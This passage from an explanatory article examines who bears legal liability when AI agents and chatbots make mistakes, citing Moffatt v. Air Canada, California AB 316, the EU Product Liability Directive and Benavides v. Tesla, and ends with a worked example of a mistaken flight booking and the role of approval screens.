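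Banks also use approval to shift responsibility when the assistant is their own. Bank of America's virtual assistant, Erica, can transfer money and pay bills. The bank's terms warn that Erica may misunderstand a request, and they make customers responsible for checking that the screen reflects what they asked for. Regulation E still limits how far the bank can rely on that term, but if a customer confirms a transfer to the wrong relative, the bank can point out that the customer had agreed to check the screen.

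### Companies that use or make the agent

A company usually can't avoid liability to outsiders by showing that no person approved what its software did. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission", found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

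The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, so it doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned bad information rather than a purchase. The reasoning would still apply to an airline whose agent wrongly told a family that their fare included checked bags. It doesn't help a family whose own agent picked the wrong weekend, because the airline gave them no false information.

California has put part of this principle into a statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, anyone sued for harm caused by AI that they developed, modified or used may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise any other defence, including that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly to blame. If an agent deleted a customer's files, the AI company could not argue that the agent acted autonomously, but it could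 still argue that the customer was partly to blame for approving the deletion.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is more favourable to people harmed by software. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and in some cases must presume a defect. A company can't exclude this liability in its terms.

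The directive doesn't cover the loss on the holiday flights, because it excludes purely financial losses. It does cover injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. A family whose photographs were deleted by an agent could claim the cost of recovering them, but Lemkin could not, because his agent deleted a business database. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on fault-based claims involving AI, so financial losses remain mostly a matter for contract and national law.

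Under the directive, an approval can help either the company or the user. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage, so a user who confirmed "permanently delete 4,000 photos" could receive less or nothing. If the screen read "tidy up storage", the user could argue that the misleading label was itself a defect, because a product's presentation is relevant to whether it is defective under the directive.

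### When a person was supposed to be watching

Two car accident cases show how courts divide fault when an automated system fails under human supervision. In 2019 a driver in Florida was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring her boyfriend.

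In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It valued the harm at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal.

The driver admitted he had not been watching the road, and Tesla blamed him entirely. The jury agreed that he was mostly at fault but still found Tesla responsible for how it had designed and presented the system. A company whose approval screen encourages users to approve carelessly could face a similar argument.

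Criminal law doesn't divide blame into percentages. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, only the safety driver faced charges, and she received three years' probation. Federal accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its drivers badly and done too little about their tendency to stop paying attention.

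Both cases involved a death. When a mistake costs only money, US courts usually restrict negligence claims between parties who have a contract. A user whose agent books the wrong flight would probably have to rely on her contract with the provider, or on consumer protection law, instead of asking a jury to divide the fault.

### The holiday flights under four arrangements

Suppose the family in Wagman's example wanted to leave on 19 June, but their agent spent $2,300 on non-refundable flights for 12 June. In the first three rows of the table, the agent paid by credit card, and in the last it paid from the family's bank account. US law applies in all four.

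| Arrangement | Who probably bears the loss | Legal basis | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent approved the booking on a screen that showed 12 June | The family | They authorised this exact purchase, and the airline will provide the flight it sold | Very little, if the screen was clear |
| The agent followed a signed mandate that limited the price and airline but not the date | The family | The agent had authority, and the airline will provide the flight it sold | Whether the provider must pay if the family gave the agent the date and it left the date out of the mandate |
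| The agent broke a mandate that allowed only flights on 19 June, and the airline skipped its check | The airline | It had the limit, so it could not reasonably believe that the agent had authority | Regulation Z's commentary makes cardholders responsible for people who exceed their authority, and courts have not settled how it applies to a signed mandate |
| An outside agent logged in to the family's bank account and paid from it | The family | Regulation E's exception for access devices, backed by the bank's terms | Whether a program counts as a "person", and whether regulators will accept the terms |

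In the third row, the family may also have a right to cancel under the rule on agreed security procedures in US electronic contract law. If the agent had instead broken the $2,800 price limit, the family's complaint would be against the credential provider that issued the payment token, because the merchant doesn't normally see that limit under Google's protocol.

The family could lose that advantage by approving the mistake. If the agent sent a message about a good fare on 12 June and a parent tapped Approve without checking the date, the approval would replace the limit in the mandate, and the family would bear the loss instead of the airline.

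In the second row, the family's best claim is against the company that provides the agent. According to Goodwin, this is the part of the law that is still unsettled, and the answer depends on what the user asked for, how the agent understood it and what records exist. The provider's terms may limit what the family can recover. Few people would hire a lawyer over $2,300, so many such disputes would end with whatever customer service offers.

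A clear message soon after the purchase might save the money in every row of the table, because it gives the family another chance to catch the mistake if they missed it on an approval screen. US airlines must generally either hold a fare for 24 hours or let customers who book directly at least a week before departure cancel within 24 hours without a penalty, even on non-refundable fares. If the agent told the family about the booking that evening and someone noticed the wrong date, they might get a full refund without having to show who was at fault.

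### Whom an approval protects

An approval lets the user stop a bad purchase, and it also protects her if the seller doesn't deliver what she approved or charges a different price. The user in OpenAI's launch video approved a set of herbs for $66.30. If the seller had charged $96.30 or sent a single pot of basil, the record of her approval would have shown what the two sides had agreed. Without that record, she would have had only a vague request for a gift costing about $100.

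The same record protects the seller and the agent's provider when the purchase matches the screen but isn't what the user wanted. That protection depends on what the screen showed. A log that contains only a name and a time can't prove that the user saw the departure date, and a copy of a screen without the date supports the user's claim that the provider misled her. Providers and users both have reason to want a full copy, at least when they believe the screen was fair.

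When a customer has given an AI agent her bank login, the bank's terms already treat her as having authorised the payments it makes. Her approval of a payment in the agent's app therefore adds little to the bank's protection, and it doesn't help her in a dispute with the bank.

An employee's approval usually gives a company no defence against claims by outsiders. A company that pays a fraudster £8,000 that it owed a supplier still owes the supplier that amount, whoever approved the payment.

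The bookkeeper is unlikely to have to repay that money herself. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that an employer could recover a loss from a careless employee, but British insurers later agreed not to enforce such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. She is more likely to lose her job. Her best protection is a copy of the approval screen, because it would show that her employer's system did not flag the changed account number.
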